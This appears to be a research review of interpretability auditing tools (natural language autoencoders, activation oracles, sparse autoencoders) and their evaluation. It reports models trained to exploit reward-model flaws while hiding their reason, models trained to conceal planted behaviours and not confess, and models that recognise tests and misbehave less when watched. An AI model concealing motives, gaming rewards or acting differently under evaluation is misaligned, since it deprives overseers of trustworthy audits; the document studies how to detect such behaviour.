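Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found direct evidence that reconstruction can improve while the texts become less useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested how useful the texts were along the way. Every score improved a great deal in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts got worse at revealing how Qwen was solving a maths problem and when a passage's author had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction.

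### What the texts get wrong

The texts contain many false statements. One text for a prompt about a rabbit that steals a carrot included the false claim that the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" appeared in the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original text. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several token positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

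Deleting a true claim from the text worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

All of this concerns claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Auditors are more interested in claims about what the model is planning or suspects. Nobody can look those up, and they might be more or less reliable than claims about the prompt.

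Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during 50 extra steps at the end of training. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged.

### Independent checks

Because the texts alone can't show that they are accurate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Texts from well before the reply mentioned Russian, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is a good check because the training data could easily have contained no such examples.

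They also edited the text for a case where Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", changing the rabbit words to mouse words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on a smaller model at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

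The mouse edit might just have promoted mouse-related words, but another experiment avoids this problem. In it, the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

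Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) claims that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. It reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never expressed it there. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

These percentages depend on the counting rule. The team read 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any one of the 50 texts showed awareness. If only one text in 1,000 were a false alarm, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

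$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The team therefore rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure mostly changed as expected. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but that a figure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

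### Finding a hidden motive

The team tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a particular motive, so the correct answer was known. Anthropic had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the flaws.

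Auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well by itself and the natural language autoencoder's texts added nothing.

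The texts helped, but an auditor using them still failed at least 85% of the time. The test was also easier than a real audit, because a real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team chose one near the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, as in their other evaluations, the texts often included individual biases but no terms for the underlying motive. The choice of layer doesn't make the comparison with sparse autoencoders unfair, since the team used both tools on the same layer.

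### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is also a language model that reads hidden states, but it answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train one on three kinds of task: answering questions about a conversation, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text around a hidden state. The training data supplies the right answers, so researchers can reward the oracle for being correct rather than just for writing text that another model can decode. But they can do this only when they already know what the hidden state should contain.

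An auditor can ask an oracle about a particular suspicion, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested, but the question itself suggests an answer. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked to explain an answer in a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The natural language autoencoder gets no question, so when it mentions Russian before any Russian appears, the idea at least didn't come from the auditor.

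Both tools face an objection known as text inversion. The tool might recover the words near a hidden state and then infer an answer from those words alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because a tool that only recovers text can perform as well as one that reads the model's internal reasoning.

One way to rule out copying from nearby text is to test for something the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The autoencoder's texts named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though its training had used only the original models. However, a tool that recovered enough hints could still guess the word.

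Bazzani and Mossing compared the autoencoder's texts with the documents themselves by asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when reading the texts than when reading the document. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so an auditor who can use a stronger model to read the documents may need the hidden states less.

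### Access to internals against access to outputs

Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering every user, and had been trained further not to confess it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times per model with each set of tools.

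| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat. The helper mattered because it wrote many varied prompts at once.

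Whether access to internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The easiest targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were then trained to give answers that revealed nothing. On these, five tools that read or changed hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations and then received the same further training, the tools changed the success rate by less than one point. A tougher method of further training also penalised confessions. On models trained this way, the tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average, with either kind of initial training.

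A noisy tool can make an investigator less successful by wasting its time. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but failed to use it. For example, sparse autoencoders found features for programming contests in a model that cheated on code tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

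Tools that read a model's internals also helped in some cases. Some of the models criticised AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

An investigator is allowed ten guesses and gets full marks even if nine are wrong, so we can learn little from these success rates about how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

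### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test from behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses. Another agent then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those responses.

When Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min", it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

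Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. They gave the transcript and the claim to a strong language model and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some of these predictors could also use a tool to read Gemma's hidden states. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims.

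| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls, showing more token positions, or having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight made no difference.

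The predictors did use the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the problem is that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. The autoencoder's texts usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. This is another example of the gap between association and intervention. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The texts mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default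 would make no difference.

The test excluded steering and patching, since changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment. It therefore shows only that reading hidden states with these three tools added nothing beyond what a transcript provided, not that access to internals is useless. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

The team also reconsidered the natural language autoencoder's published successes. They described four puzzling behaviours to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before Anthropic published the method, and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the autoencoder had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts. An auditor could therefore have come up with these causes from the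 behaviour alone, though the autoencoder's texts may still have helped the researchers choose between them.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The same three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to spot because the narrow training behind them leaves traces that don't fit the prompt. If a model has been trained to have a hidden fixation on the moon, "moon" may turn up in its hidden states when the prompt is about tax. But the parameter names that misled Gemma were in the prompt, so their presence did not look suspicious.

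Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily tools find it. They trained versions of two small models, of about 1 billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from the training method.

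Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. The rate was 10.8% for the most realistic training method, which altered part of the model's original training data so that the quirk developed alongside everything else. It was 16.3% for new models trained to imitate the quirky ones. Repeating some of the training with the data in a different order changed the results little, so the differences are unlikely to be random.

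No simple rule predicted which models would be hard. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although researchers had expected it to hide the quirks. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and between the two models. A good result on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence about another, and probably weaker evidence about a natural one.

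Even these results were probably optimistic, because the main tests let the tools compare each model with its state before the quirk was planted. Developers investigating a flaw that emerged during ordinary training often have no clean version to compare with. But the models were tiny and the quirks harmless, and a planted behaviour that is harder to find isn't necessarily more realistic. Nobody knows which method of planting best resembles how a large model might acquire a dangerous goal.

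### Judging methods by tasks

Tools often disappoint in tests like these, so perhaps researchers should test them sooner, as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they explain why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now start from a practical goal and choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would show progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and introducing new ones only if those fail.

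Their example of good practice is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, misbehaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. They did not need a complete account of the model to do this.

The argument draws heavily on the team's work with sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt hidden states with a given number of features. In hindsight, they couldn't say what a slightly lower error meant, and after six months they had learned little about whether the features were a good way to understand a model. They learned more from trying the features on tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on a few learned features would handle unfamiliar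 data better than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget specific knowledge also went badly. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration.

Critics reply that a method's success on one task doesn't show when it will work on others. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation can pass one test and may fail elsewhere. The auditing results support this point, since activation oracles found a planted bias in 14 of 16 runs but did not help predict the effects of ordinary edits. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging everything against simple baselines favours any method that beats them, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It considers natural language autoencoders a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of a hidden state produced the text, and the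 text may be invented.

However, a mechanism that nobody has tested on a task is no safer a guide to new situations. Its description of how the model works may be wrong, even if it seems like it should generalise. For example, theory suggested that sparse autoencoder probes would do better on unfamiliar data, and only testing them on a task showed that they did not.

Critics are right that a single task isn't enough, but the remedy is to use varied tasks rather than none. A claimed mechanism is most useful when researchers can use it to predict where a method should stop working. For example, if they believe that a feature makes a model favour Russia's interests, they can predict which policy questions the model will answer the same way after they suppress that feature, and then ask those questions too.
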